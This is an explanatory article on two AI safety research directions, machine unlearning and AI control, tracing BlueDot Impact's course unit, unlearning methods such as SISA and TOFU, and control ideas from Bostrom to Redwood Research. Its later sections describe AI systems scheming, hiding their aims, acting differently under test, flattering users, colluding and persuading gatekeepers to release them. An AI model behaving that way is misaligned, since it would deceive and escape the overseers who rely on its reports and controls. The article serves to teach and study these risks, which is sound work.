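# AI control and machine unlearning: two research directions taught in an alignment course

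## What AI control and machine unlearning are, and why a course taught them together

AI control and machine unlearning are two areas of AI safety research. AI control is the study of how people can use a model safely when nobody can be sure that it shares its developers' aims. Researchers limit what the model can do and set up a monitor (a person, a program or another AI model) that reviews its work and can raise an alarm or stop it. Machine unlearning, in safety work, is the study of how to remove dangerous knowledge that a model has already learned, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers.

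*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) points out that unlearning was mainly used for privacy and deleting people's data before it was applied to AI safety. In June 2024 BlueDot Impact, a British non-profit that runs online courses on AI safety, put unlearning and control into a single week of its course on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Student groups then used that week in their own courses. The pairing was partly a matter of scheduling, but there is also some connection between the subjects, which takes a few basic terms to explain.

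### Models, weights and releases

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Nobody writes its rules by hand. It consists of a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections of different strengths. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, describes how training adjusts these strengths, called weights, when the model makes mistakes. A finished model is essentially a very large file of weights. Information about French grammar or nerve agents is spread through that file, with no single entry an engineer could delete, which is largely why unlearning is a research problem.

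A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but its hidden activations change with the input. These are the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the first layers of an image-processing model may respond to edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces. Some unlearning methods disturb the activations that a dangerous topic triggers, and some monitors check activations for signs of trouble.

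Most of a model's knowledge enters during pretraining, when developers run billions or trillions of examples through it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so a developer who finds something unwanted in the result will be reluctant to start again. Fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, costs much less. Developers train the model further on a smaller set of examples, or reward it for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. They can use fine-tuning for refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. O'Brien writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the weakness of refusal training is that the unsafe knowledge stays in the weights. Researchers call this suppression, because the model has only learned to withhold what it knows, and much of the argument about unlearning is over whether a given method does more than that.

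A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. Most people use AI systems, which combine one or more models with other parts. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window, web access and filters that can block harmful content. An AI agent is a system in which the model pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a memory and a computer it can operate. An agent matters more for safety than an equally intelligent chatbot because it can take harmful actions itself, such as deleting files, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person follows it.

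The distinction between model and system also separates the two research directions. Unlearning changes the weights, so its effect goes wherever the model goes. Control mostly changes the system around the model, such as which tools the model may use, who reads its output, and what happens when an alarm goes off. Control therefore depends on how the developer releases the model. With a closed-weight release, the developer keeps the weights and customers reach the model through a website or programming interface, so the developer's filters and monitors stay in place. With an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights and run or modify them. The developer cannot take such a release back, and Bengio and colleagues warn that bad actors can use fine-tuning to remove the safety protections. A monitor on the developer's servers cannot help when someone runs the model on their own computer.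 Unlearning might help, provided that it really removes the knowledge and a little fine-tuning does not bring it back.

### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse and misalignment are two different risks from a capable model. In misuse, a person wants to do harm and the model helps, though it may be working exactly as its developers designed it. In misalignment, the model pursues aims that its developers did not intend, which can happen even when everyone who built and used it meant well. Bengio and colleagues make much the same distinction, classifying biological, chemical and cyber attacks under "malicious use" and loss of control under "malfunctions".

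Adam Gleave, in the talk *AGI Safety*, compares misuse with the dangers of nuclear physics, which gave people both energy and bombs. Misuse is a serious problem but a familiar kind, with some twentieth-century experience to draw on. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

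Misalignment is harder to picture, and the better-documented examples are mild. Gleave's example is sycophancy. A language model asked to comment on an argument gives a fairly neutral view, but it calls the argument excellent if told that the user loves it and terrible if told that the user hates it. Many developers were trying to prevent this, and training on human feedback made some forms of it worse. The example shows that training can instil a tendency nobody asked for, and that developers can know about it and still fail to remove it. It cannot show that a model will one day scheme against its owners, and Gleave says that flattery is a long way from catastrophe. But if a model had reason to hide an unwanted tendency, developers might not even know about it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker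 evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

Unlearning mainly addresses misuse. If a model no longer holds the information a would-be poisoner needs, the poisoner's intentions and skill with prompts matter much less. Control mainly addresses misalignment. Its users treat the model as untrusted, meaning that it is capable enough to do serious harm and nobody has shown it to be free of harmful aims. They then restrict the model so that it could do little damage even if it had such aims.

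The purposes of the two directions overlap. Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, argues that removing information would also make powerful AI systems easier to control. A model with harmful aims cannot use facts it lacks, and a criminal customer cannot get them from it, at least when the facts are hard to work out again. Roger adds that some abilities cannot reasonably be unlearned, that there will be more of them as models improve, and that the approach will not reduce the danger from a radically superintelligent system. Monitoring, in turn, is already used against misuse. As discussed under Roger's post, a company can rarely tell whether an account belongs to a student or a professional hacker, so many AI companies rely on monitoring what accounts do and training models to refuse.

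Researchers also use "unlearning" to mean different things. Barez and colleagues define it as the ability to "selectively forget or suppress" specific types of knowledge, which includes methods that leave the knowledge in the weights. Roger wants a stricter standard, under which the information is removed from the weights. Suppression may often be good enough for a company that keeps its weights private, but open-weight models need the stricter standard.

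### The unit in BlueDot Impact's course

BlueDot Impact's alignment course had a learning phase, in which participants read and met for discussion, followed by four weeks of individual projects. The fifth unit, "Robustness unlearning and control", also covered adversarial robustness, which is a system's ability to keep behaving as intended when someone deliberately searches for inputs that make it fail.

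The unit first appeared in the round of the course that began in June 2024. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* for the March 2024 round goes straight from scalable oversight (how people can supervise AI systems on work too complex for them to judge directly) to mechanistic interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). BlueDot's *June 2024 alignment course updates* gives the organisers' reasons for adding the unit. Control had been part of the week on technical governance, where it "kind of worked" but was slightly out of place, and that week was too full. Robustness and unlearning were active research areas that the course had left out and participants had asked about, and BlueDot thought them important for preventing both catastrophic misuse and loss of control. The learning phase also had only seven sessions, while most of BlueDot's courses had eight.

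So the topics were grouped in large part for practical reasons. The grouping should not be read as a theory of the field, though the organisers did supply a common thread. Each unit in BlueDot Impact's course outline has a guiding question, and this unit's was "Can we prevent oversight methods from being gamed?" The question follows from the previous unit, on extending human feedback to more powerful models, because once people have a way to supervise a model, they should ask who might get round it. Robustness deals with the possibility that users will, with cleverly built prompts, and control with the possibility that the model itself will. Unlearning fits the question least well, because it reduces what someone gains by gaming oversight rather than making oversight harder to game.

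BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5: Robustness unlearning and control* lists five core readings, for which it allows an hour and forty minutes:

- *Adversarial Machine Learning explained with examples*, an introductory video
- *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*
- *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*
- *Measuring and Reducing Malicious Use With Unlearning*, which introduced the WMDP benchmark, a test of hazardous knowledge
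- *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion*

Two of these are on robustness, two on unlearning and one on control. Both optional readings are also on robustness.

Each week, participants did two to three hours of reading and written exercises on their own, then joined their cohort of about five other people for a two-hour video call led by an expert in AI safety, according to AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course*, BlueDot's prospectus for the 2024 rounds. Under the March 2024 plans, participants began the call by writing down their open questions and discussing the main ones. In one common activity, they each wrote an answer to a prompt, compared it with a partner's and then shared it with the whole group. In another, two partners took turns teaching each other a case from memory, and each then explained the other's case to the group. The calls ended with participants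 writing down their takeaways.

In the course's own review of the June round, *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) reports an average rating above 4 for every reading in the new unit, though some participants found the introductory video too basic. Participants saw control as the less relevant topic of the week, and BlueDot considered dropping it because nothing later in the course built on it, there were few good resources, and people could easily pick it up later. The extra week probably also reduced attendance somewhat, with 67% of participants present at session 8, compared with 71% at that stage in the March round. These figures come from one round of one course, and only people who did a reading rated it. They are decent evidence of how participants received the materials, but they help little in judging whether control and unlearning belong together.

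A better argument for teaching them together appeared later in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026), which argues that limiting what a model can do should be a separate goal from shaping its behaviour to suit people's preferences. The paper groups the available methods into three layers: choosing the training data, intervening on the model's weights or internal representations (which includes unlearning), and putting guardrails on the inputs, outputs and actions of the system in use. Because each layer fails in its own way, the paper recommends combining them. On this view, unlearning and control are related because neither depends on the model having good values. The similarity is limited, because a guardrail can be designed with only hostile users in mind, whereas AI control has to account for a hostile model.

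### How other courses arranged the subjects

BlueDot allowed student societies and other local groups to reuse its materials, and the unit spread to other programmes. The Carnegie AI Safety Initiative's *AI Alignment Reading Group* (2025), whose reading list drew on BlueDot's course, held a session on the three subjects on 21 March 2025. The session plan, *Robustness, Unlearning, and Control*, set aside half an hour for the WMDP paper and twenty minutes for the control paper. It listed a critique of each direction as further reading: *The Case Against AI Control Research* and *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*. In autumn 2025 TAISI, an AI safety group in Toronto, ran a fellowship whose curriculum it described as almost a copy of BlueDot's, with the same fifth week.

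MIT AI Alignment, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, paired control with a different topic. Its *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week introductory reading group, has a week on "Control & Scalable Oversight". *Week 5* explains that both address the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors, under increasingly pessimistic assumptions. Scalable oversight helps limited overseers judge difficult work, while control is for models that are actively trying to subvert the safety measures. Between the two, the week covers reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer. This grouping is tidier than BlueDot's, but it excludes unlearning, which appears only in the title of one further reading, about a method for checking whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. The shortage of material on control that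 BlueDot faced in 2024 had also passed. The MIT week lists 39 readings beyond its four core ones, and about a dozen of those 39 are on control.

BlueDot has since separated the subjects as well. In 2025 it decided that its older courses were not comprehensive enough for the pace of AI progress. After interviewing more than fifty experts, it planned a new set around defence in depth, the principle of stacking independent safeguards so that one can fail without disaster. Its *Course portfolio vision* places control and robustness in a layer called "constrain", which is meant to keep AI systems in check even if they have dangerous capabilities. The alignment course's successor, *Technical AI Safety*, takes six days or six weeks. Control, which the organisers had nearly dropped, now opens *Unit 5: Minimising harm*, where its introductory readings sit beside others on filtering a model's inputs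 and outputs. The course covers hazardous knowledge three units earlier, in *Unit 2: Training safer models*, among readings on the choice of training data. That unit emphasises data filtering, which means removing documents on dangerous topics before training.

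## Unlearning as the deletion of training data, 2015 to 2023

Cao and Yang introduced machine unlearning in 2015. They wanted systems "capable of forgetting certain data and their lineages, completely and quickly" (quoted in Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026, *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*). The lineage of a piece of data is everything a system has computed from it, including any model. Most early research had a legal motive. People were gaining the right to have their data deleted, but deleting a record from a database does not change a model already trained on it.

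### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives people the right to make an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay". The right applies only in certain cases, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data, when it has processed them unlawfully, or when the person withdraws consent and the organisation has no other legal ground for keeping them. It has exceptions for freedom of expression, legal claims, public health and some research. An organisation that has published the data must also take reasonable steps to tell others who process them that the person wants links and copies erased. The article does not mention models trained on the data.

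A hospital can delete a patient's record, but a model trained on that record may have memorised part of it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, explain why nobody can simply subtract the record from a neural network. Training uses the data in small random batches, and each adjustment to the weights depends on all the adjustments before it. A record therefore affects every step after its first use, and there is no efficient way to measure its effect on the final weights.

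Deleting training data is easier with simpler models. If a model depends on its data only through an average, an engineer can store the total and the count, subtract one person's figure from the total and recompute. Cao and Yang's method worked on this principle. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), it placed a small number of summations between the data and the learning algorithm, so deleting data required updating only a few sums. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that this works when the algorithm's queries to the data are fixed in advance. Deep neural networks do not meet this condition, because how each batch changes the network depends on its training so far.

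Language models have since made the problem more pressing. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, though a court later overturned the decision.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Let D be the training data and F the forget set, the part of D whose influence should be removed. The retain set is D without F. The obvious way to remove F's influence is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. This new model is called the retraining baseline, and it cannot contain any influence from F because it was not trained on F. An unlearning method starts from the model trained on D and aims to reach the same result with less computation.

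Training involves chance, so two runs on identical data will end with different weights. The definition of exact unlearning therefore takes "the same result" to mean the same distribution over models, which covers all the models a procedure might produce and how likely each one is. Training on D and then unlearning F must give the same distribution as training on the retain set. Because this guarantee is about the procedure, nobody can confirm exact unlearning by examining a single finished model. Bourtoule and colleagues assume that the company carries out the procedure honestly, and suggest that regulators could audit its code.

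Approximate unlearning allows the two distributions to differ, provided that the difference stays within a stated limit. Researchers can choose among several measures of distance. A common version uses two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), and requires two inequalities to hold for every set A of possible models:

Pr[unlearned model is in A] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in A] + δ

Pr[retrained model is in A] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model is in A] + δ

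Pr stands for probability and e is a constant, about 2.718. A can be any set of models, such as all those that predict that a certain patient has diabetes. The factor e^ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ adds a small fixed allowance, which matters most for outcomes that are very rare under one of the two procedures. The second inequality swaps the two models, so that unlearning also may not make an outcome much rarer than retraining would. Suppose that retraining produces a model in A 20% of the time, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.001. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, unlearning must then produce a model in A between 18.0% and 22.2% of the time. When ε and δ are both zero, the definition is the same as exact unlearning.

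The inequalities come from differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one record can affect a model. Triantafillou and colleagues observe that a model trained this way already meets the approximate definition when one person asks for deletion, so the company need not change anything. The guarantee weakens with more requests. In the simplest case, the limit for k records is k times ε. Bourtoule and colleagues reject this solution because they want a deleted record to contribute nothing. That would require setting ε to zero during training, and the model could not learn anything.

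### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to get exact unlearning without retraining everything. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), has to be in place before anyone asks for a deletion. It works as follows:

1. The company splits its data at random into separate parts called shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. It trains one model per shard, and the models exchange no information.
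3. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices. It trains on the first slice and saves the weights, then trains on the first two and saves again, and so on.
4. When the system is in use, all the models receive the same input and vote on the answer.
5. When someone asks for deletion, the company finds the shard and slice with that person's record, goes back to the weights it saved before that slice, and retrains that one model from there without the record.

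With ten shards, deleting one record means retraining only one of ten models. Slices reduce the work further. If the record is in the last slice, the company repeats only the last stage of that model's training, but averaged over all positions, slices speed up retraining by a factor of 1.5 at most.

The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If a company handles K requests together, the chance that none of them affects a given shard is (1 − 1/S)^K, where S is the number of shards. With ten shards, one request affects 10% of the data, ten random requests affect about 65%, and thirty affect about 96%. This agrees with the finding that sharding stops being worthwhile at about three requests per shard. If the unwanted material appears in every shard, all ten models need retraining and sharding saves nothing. A company that can guess who is likely to ask for deletion can group those people's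 records in a few small shards. In one simulation this reduced retraining, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%.

In experiments with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand categories, the speed-up was only 1.36 times for 39 deletions. The right category also appeared among the system's top five guesses 19.45 percentage points less often, because each model had seen too few examples of each category. Starting from a model already trained on public images recovered most of the accuracy on a similar task, but the guarantee then covers only the data added afterwards.

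SISA suits an organisation with a small model and occasional deletion requests from individuals. Researchers were still adapting it in 2026. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), for example, uses it to remove whole categories from image classifiers.

### Making a model forget Harry Potter

Large language models made the definition hard to apply. Retraining them on request was far too expensive, and much of what people wanted removed was spread across countless documents rather than contained in one person's record. *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), by Eldan and Russinovich of Microsoft, was an early attempt to deal with both problems. They tried to remove the Harry Potter books from Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model from Meta. The unlearning took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for pretraining the model.

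The simplest approach would be to penalise the model whenever it correctly predicts the next word in the books. This does a lot of damage to the model's general language ability, because most words in a novel are predictable from how English works. Penalising "Harry" after "Hello. My name is", for example, would mostly damage the model's ability to complete introductions. And if the model learns not to name Ron as Harry's best friend, it will name Hermione instead.

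Eldan and Russinovich instead worked out what a model that had never read the books might say, and trained the model to say that. First, they trained a copy of the model further on the books, until it drifted into Harry Potter at the slightest cue. Second, they had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and expressions peculiar to the books with bland replacements, such as "Skyball" for Quidditch and "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts. They ran the original model on the reworded text and recorded its score for each possible next word. They then lowered the scores of words that the over-trained copy preferred:

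generic score = original score − α × max(0, over-trained score − original score)

They set α, the strength of the correction, to 5. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model on the real text of the books, using the highest-scoring generic word as the target at each point. In one passage where the characters direct their wands, the model learned to predict "gaze" instead.

After this treatment, the model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon". On 300 prompts designed to draw out knowledge of the books, its familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Its scores on seven general tests fell by at most 2.6 percentage points. Some knowledge of the books still leaked. When asked for famous fictional schools, for example, the model listed Hogwarts, though it attributed the school to a different series.

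Eldan and Russinovich thought that only deliberate attempts to extract the knowledge could show how much was left, so they published the model and invited people to try. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) soon argued that Harry Potter was harder to remove than they had reported, and *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) showed that the model readily gave facts about the books when asked in Russian. The original study had no Llama 2 retrained without the books for comparison, so it could show that the model's answers had changed but not that the model resembled one that had never been trained on them. Eldan and Russinovich also expected difficulty with non-fiction, because a textbook has few invented names to replace and much of what it teaches is ideas.

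### A test with fictional authors

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided both problems by inventing the knowledge to be forgotten. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 200 fictional authors, each with 20 questions and answers, and fine-tuned two small language models on all of them. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the models learned these facts only during fine-tuning, the researchers could create a real retraining baseline by fine-tuning the same starting model without the chosen authors. They had in mind a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article, and questioned what it would mean for a model to forget a former president of the United States.

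To measure forgetting, TOFU computes a truth ratio for every question about the forgotten authors. This is the average probability that the model gives to several wrong answers, divided by the probability it gives to a reworded correct answer. For a question about which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in, "historical fiction" is correct and "romance" is one of the wrong answers. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of the retraining baseline, and the p-value is the model's "forget quality". A value below 0.05 means that the test detects a difference between the two models. A high value means only that this test found no difference.

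A second score, "model utility", measures how well the model retains what it should still know about the remaining invented authors, real authors and the world in general. It combines nine measurements so that one very bad result greatly lowers the whole score. Without this score, a model that had lost most of its knowledge could be mistaken for one that had forgotten only the targeted data.

Maini and colleagues tried four methods, including reversed training and training the model to answer "I do not know", and all were weak. With two authors to forget, none reached a forget quality of 0.05. With more authors to forget, some methods reached high values, but only by damaging the model so badly that it produced strings such as "running running running". The damage was also greater on subjects closer to the forgotten material. In one run with ten authors to forget, knowledge of the other invented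 authors fell sharply, knowledge of real authors fell less, and general knowledge hardly changed.

Methods improved quickly. In June 2024 *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the two-author task, and by December 2025 *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) called TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. But TOFU is easy in the respect that matters most for safety, because its facts have a single known source, whereas facts about chemistry are spread over much of the internet.

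### The dispute over the word

By 2026 researchers were using "unlearning" for almost any attempt to make a model stop producing something. In *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to restrict the word to its older meaning of removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, with success judged against retraining without that set. They would call other methods suppression, editing, refusal or another fitting term. They class the Harry Potter study as editing because it taught the model replacement answers.

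Yoon, Jun and No mainly argue that deleting records and removing a capability are different kinds of goal. Which records a company must delete is a matter of fact, but making a model forget how to make bombs requires someone to decide how much ordinary chemistry it should forget too. Using the word "unlearning" for both also leads to bad tests. They complain that several later studies used TOFU without its retraining baseline and counted wrong answers as forgetting, so a model could pass by refusing to answer. They classify WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge on BlueDot's reading list, as a measure of suppressed capability.

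They also describe a case in which counting wrong answers would not show whether unlearning had worked. A company trains a model on another firm's worked mathematical solutions without permission and later has to remove them. It could make the model refuse those problems, but the model would keep any general mathematical skill it had gained from them. A model retrained without the solutions might lack that skill, in which case proper unlearning should remove it too.

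Triantafillou and colleagues also distinguish two problems that share a name, but they assign the names the other way round. They call the removal of specific examples "untraining", and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour of which the forget set is only a sample. Suppose a model has learned to recognise circles from many pictures. After untraining two of the pictures, it can still recognise circles, including those two, because it also learned from the other pictures. Unlearning circles should leave it no better at recognising them than the baseline, a model trained without any pictures of circles, including those outside the forget set.

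This distinction has practical consequences. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods performed adequately when researchers had found all the bad examples but failed badly when they had found only some. But their own definition is hard to apply. They admit that nobody may be able to list every example of a behaviour in a large dataset, and that some general abilities have no natural set of examples to leave out. The two papers also classify the Harry Potter study differently, since Triantafillou and colleagues list it under untraining.

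There is a reasonable case for using "unlearning" more broadly. Xu and colleagues point out that an unlearning request for a language model need not identify any training data, because a fact or skill may come from records nobody can trace. An AI agent may also store the information in a memory that was never part of its training data. Yoon, Jun and No grant that the broader aims serve real needs in safety and product policy, and that the methods can often work without the original training data. For dangerous knowledge, the strict definition can give the wrong result. If a company deletes one document on nerve agents and a hundred others contain the same information, the retrained model will still contain it, and Yoon, Jun and No accept that a correctly unlearned model should too. Deleting the document may satisfy a copyright holder, but it doesn't keep the information from someone who wants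 to poison people.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Yoon, Jun and No would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if researchers added qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", and tied each to its own guarantee and baseline. Xu and colleagues keep the broad term but similarly ask researchers to state what they meant to remove, which parts of the system they changed, and what their tests can establish about the result.

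## From confining AI to AI control, up to 2024

Versions of AI control are much older than language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program so that it could pass information only to whoever had called it. For example, a company might want to run someone else's program on its accounts without the program's owner learning what was in them.

By the 1990s writers on AI were applying the idea to machines cleverer than people. Eric Drexler argued that researchers could confine such machines, examine their results and use them safely. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge disagreed in a 1993 essay, quoted in *satchlj's shortform*. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of the masters' time. Vinge had little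 doubt that within some years the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that would also set him free. In March 2002 Yudkowsky played an AI in a text chat and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it, and the gatekeeper gave in.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined what they called an Oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They thought an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

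### Bostrom on limiting an AI's capabilities

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) organized these proposals into a general scheme. It starts from a problem familiar to economists. Someone who hires an agent to find a house cannot easily tell how many houses the agent looked at, and the agent wants the fee but will not have to live in the house. A developer has a similar problem with an AI, and a far worse one if the AI is superintelligent, meaning much more capable than people at practically all intellectual work. Bostrom's remedies fall into two groups, as John Danaher explains in a summary for the IEET, a technology ethics institute. Capability control limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection tries to give it goals that serve human interests.

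Capability control includes keeping the AI in a physical or informational "box", weakening it, and setting tripwires that shut the project down if the AI crosses some limit. Bostrom found gaps in all of these. An AI in a sealed room might send radio signals by moving electrons in its processors. Someone has to read what comes out of the box, and a clever AI could persuade that person to do what it wants. Developers may weaken the AI so much that it becomes ordinary software, or so little that it overcomes the handicap. Even an AI that could process only facts about peptide chemistry might infer a good deal about other subjects. Developers may also lose patience with a tripwire that keeps shutting the project down.

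Bostrom also considered rewarding an AI for good behaviour. Suppose an AI wants only certain secret strings of numbers, which its owners hand over one at a time and will destroy if it tries to seize them. The first string gives the AI 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the second gives 99% of what remains, and so on. If the AI cooperates, its risk of losing the next string is below 1%, and if it rebels, the risk is at least 2%. If the greatest possible satisfaction is 1, cooperating is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 from the next string alone. Rebelling is worth at most 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, assuming that an AI that loses one string gets no more. The AI should therefore cooperate, however many strings it might win by rebelling. Bostrom was still doubtful, because the AI might distrust the people who hold the strings, or worry that someone would replace them, and take dangerous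 precautions.

These limits work only if people foresee what the AI might try, and a more capable AI will think of more things that nobody foresaw. *Superintelligence 20*, the notes of an online reading group, summarises Bostrom's conclusion that capability control is a short-term measure and that developers will at some point have to choose the AI's motives. They would need to do so before it became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be able to resist.

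Some readers thought Bostrom too pessimistic about limiting what an AI can do. Brian Clegg, whose review *Superintelligence 13* quotes, wanted more attention to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. The reading group's notes compared capability control to slowing down AI research, since it gains time only until someone else's uncontrolled AI overtakes the controlled one. But they added that a controlled AI with bad goals might still do useful work, or at least help people reach a more stable situation. They mentioned Paul Christiano's scheme for using an unfriendly AI to solve some kinds of problem, and their suggestions for further research included "Devise uses for a malicious but constrained AI". Nine years later, AI control researchers took up much the same project.

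### Motives and options

*Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (Carlsmith, 2025) has since given a clearer account of the choice between limiting an AI and improving its motives. In this account, an AI goes rogue when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best option for behaving well. Motivation control changes what the AI wants, while option control takes its wants as given and changes the choices it faces. A bank uses motivation control when it tries to hire honest clerks and option control when it locks the vault.

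An AI's options depend on its abilities as well as its surroundings, so Carlsmith counts unlearning as a possible form of option control, alongside the monitoring and restriction used in AI control. He also divides the AI's surroundings into oversight, like the guards in a prison, and fixed barriers, like the bars.

Option control also includes making good behaviour more attractive, which develops Bostrom's idea of rewarding an AI. A company might promise an AI some benefit for reporting its own misalignment, and provide it only if the company can verify the report. The AI would have to believe the promise, which is difficult if researchers regularly feed it false information to test it. An AI that wants as much of the world's resources as it can get might also want too much in return. Carlsmith is more hopeful about an AI whose wants are short-term or easily satisfied.

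Carlsmith largely agrees with Bostrom about the long run. He thinks the main difficulty is that a very capable AI may use strategies that people could not have anticipated or would not recognise in use. He recommends using both kinds of control as fully as possible, but thinks option control is most promising for earlier, weaker systems. He expects developers to need a mature science of motivation control as well by the time they build superintelligence.

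### What changed in late 2023

Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, introduced AI control as a research direction in December 2023, in the control paper on BlueDot's reading list. The paper found that, in a simple programming setting, precautions could make an untrusted model substantially safer to use while keeping most of its usefulness. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024) then argued for the approach more generally, proposing that companies make sure their safety measures would prevent unacceptable outcomes even if a model deliberately tried to defeat them. Researchers call a model that hides its aims while working to gain power a "scheming" model.

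AI control differs from the casual optimism that came before it mainly by assuming that the model is hostile. When machine-learning researchers first heard that AI might one day take over, many replied that people would simply keep it under control. According to Redwood, they usually ignored the possibility that AIs would evade detection, cooperate with one another and undermine the measures against them. Redwood agreed with the sceptics that such proposals fail, and wanted overseers to plan for these behaviours from the start.

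It also set a more modest goal than containing a superintelligence. It focused on the first "transformatively useful" systems, those that could substantially reduce the risk from later AIs, for instance by greatly speeding up safety research.

Redwood compared the approach to how companies protect themselves against their own staff. A company that takes security seriously cannot be sure that none of its employees works for a competitor or a foreign government, so it sets up its systems to prevent a few disloyal employees from doing unacceptable damage. Similarly, a developer can try to make its models loyal and still plan for the possibility that it has failed.

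The measures broadly consist of watching what the model does, limiting what it can reach, having people review its work, and stopping the system when something looks wrong. All of them have drawbacks. A model with less access can do fewer jobs, human reviewers are slow and expensive, and every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. Stopping the system can itself be dangerous. Carlsmith gives the extreme case of an AI helping to fight a war, where freezing it might let the enemy invade.

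A model that is switched off is perfectly safe but does no work, so control researchers look for measures that reduce the risk a lot while losing little useful work. Keeping that loss small also matters commercially, because a company that finds its precautions too expensive may drop them, or lose business to a competitor that never had any.

### The argument for control

The argument begins with the fact that a model's intentions are hard to verify. A well-meaning model and a scheming model that wants people to trust it both behave well in tests. Carlsmith (2025) describes the underlying problem as "generalization without room for mistakes" in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. Developers need to know whether a model would turn down a real chance to seize power, but they cannot safely give it one to find out. They have to infer the answer from its behaviour in safe situations, and if they are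 wrong, they may not get a second try.

Ernest Davis, a critic of Bostrom quoted in *Superintelligence 20*, thought that giving an AI acceptable motives would be comparatively easy. He argued that an AI able to manipulate people would have to understand what they consider moral, and he saw no clear reason why developers could not then get it to follow that morality. He suggested telling it to do nothing that a chosen group of admirable dead people would mostly have seriously disapproved of. They had to be dead so that the AI could not change their minds. Davis may be right that understanding morality is the easier part for an AI. But an AI could understand morality without following it, as confidence tricksters do, and a company would still need a way to check that the instruction had worked.

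It is easier to test what a model can do under given limits than what it intends to do. One learning objective of MIT AI Alignment's week on control is for students to be able to explain why assuming that a model is scheming makes safety claims easier to evaluate. A barrier that the model cannot get past works whether or not the model is scheming. Testers can try their hardest to cause harm with the model under the planned restrictions, and if they fail, that is some evidence that the model would fail too.

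That evidence is imperfect, because the model may hide some of its abilities during the tests or think of something the testers did not. Redwood suggested that if tests put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, the real chance might be more like 5% to 20%. This is still useful to know, but far from a guarantee. Redwood also thought that GPT-4 could be trusted because it was too weak to be a plausible schemer. Developers can rely on that reasoning much less in 2026, after AI agents broke into real companies' systems during tests.

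Finally, using an imperfect model safely could give researchers more time and let them get useful work from it, including work on alignment, before they have solved alignment. Redwood would count it as a success if overseers caught the model trying to do harm, because the AI company would then know it had a serious problem and would be much more likely to shut the model down until it had a solution.

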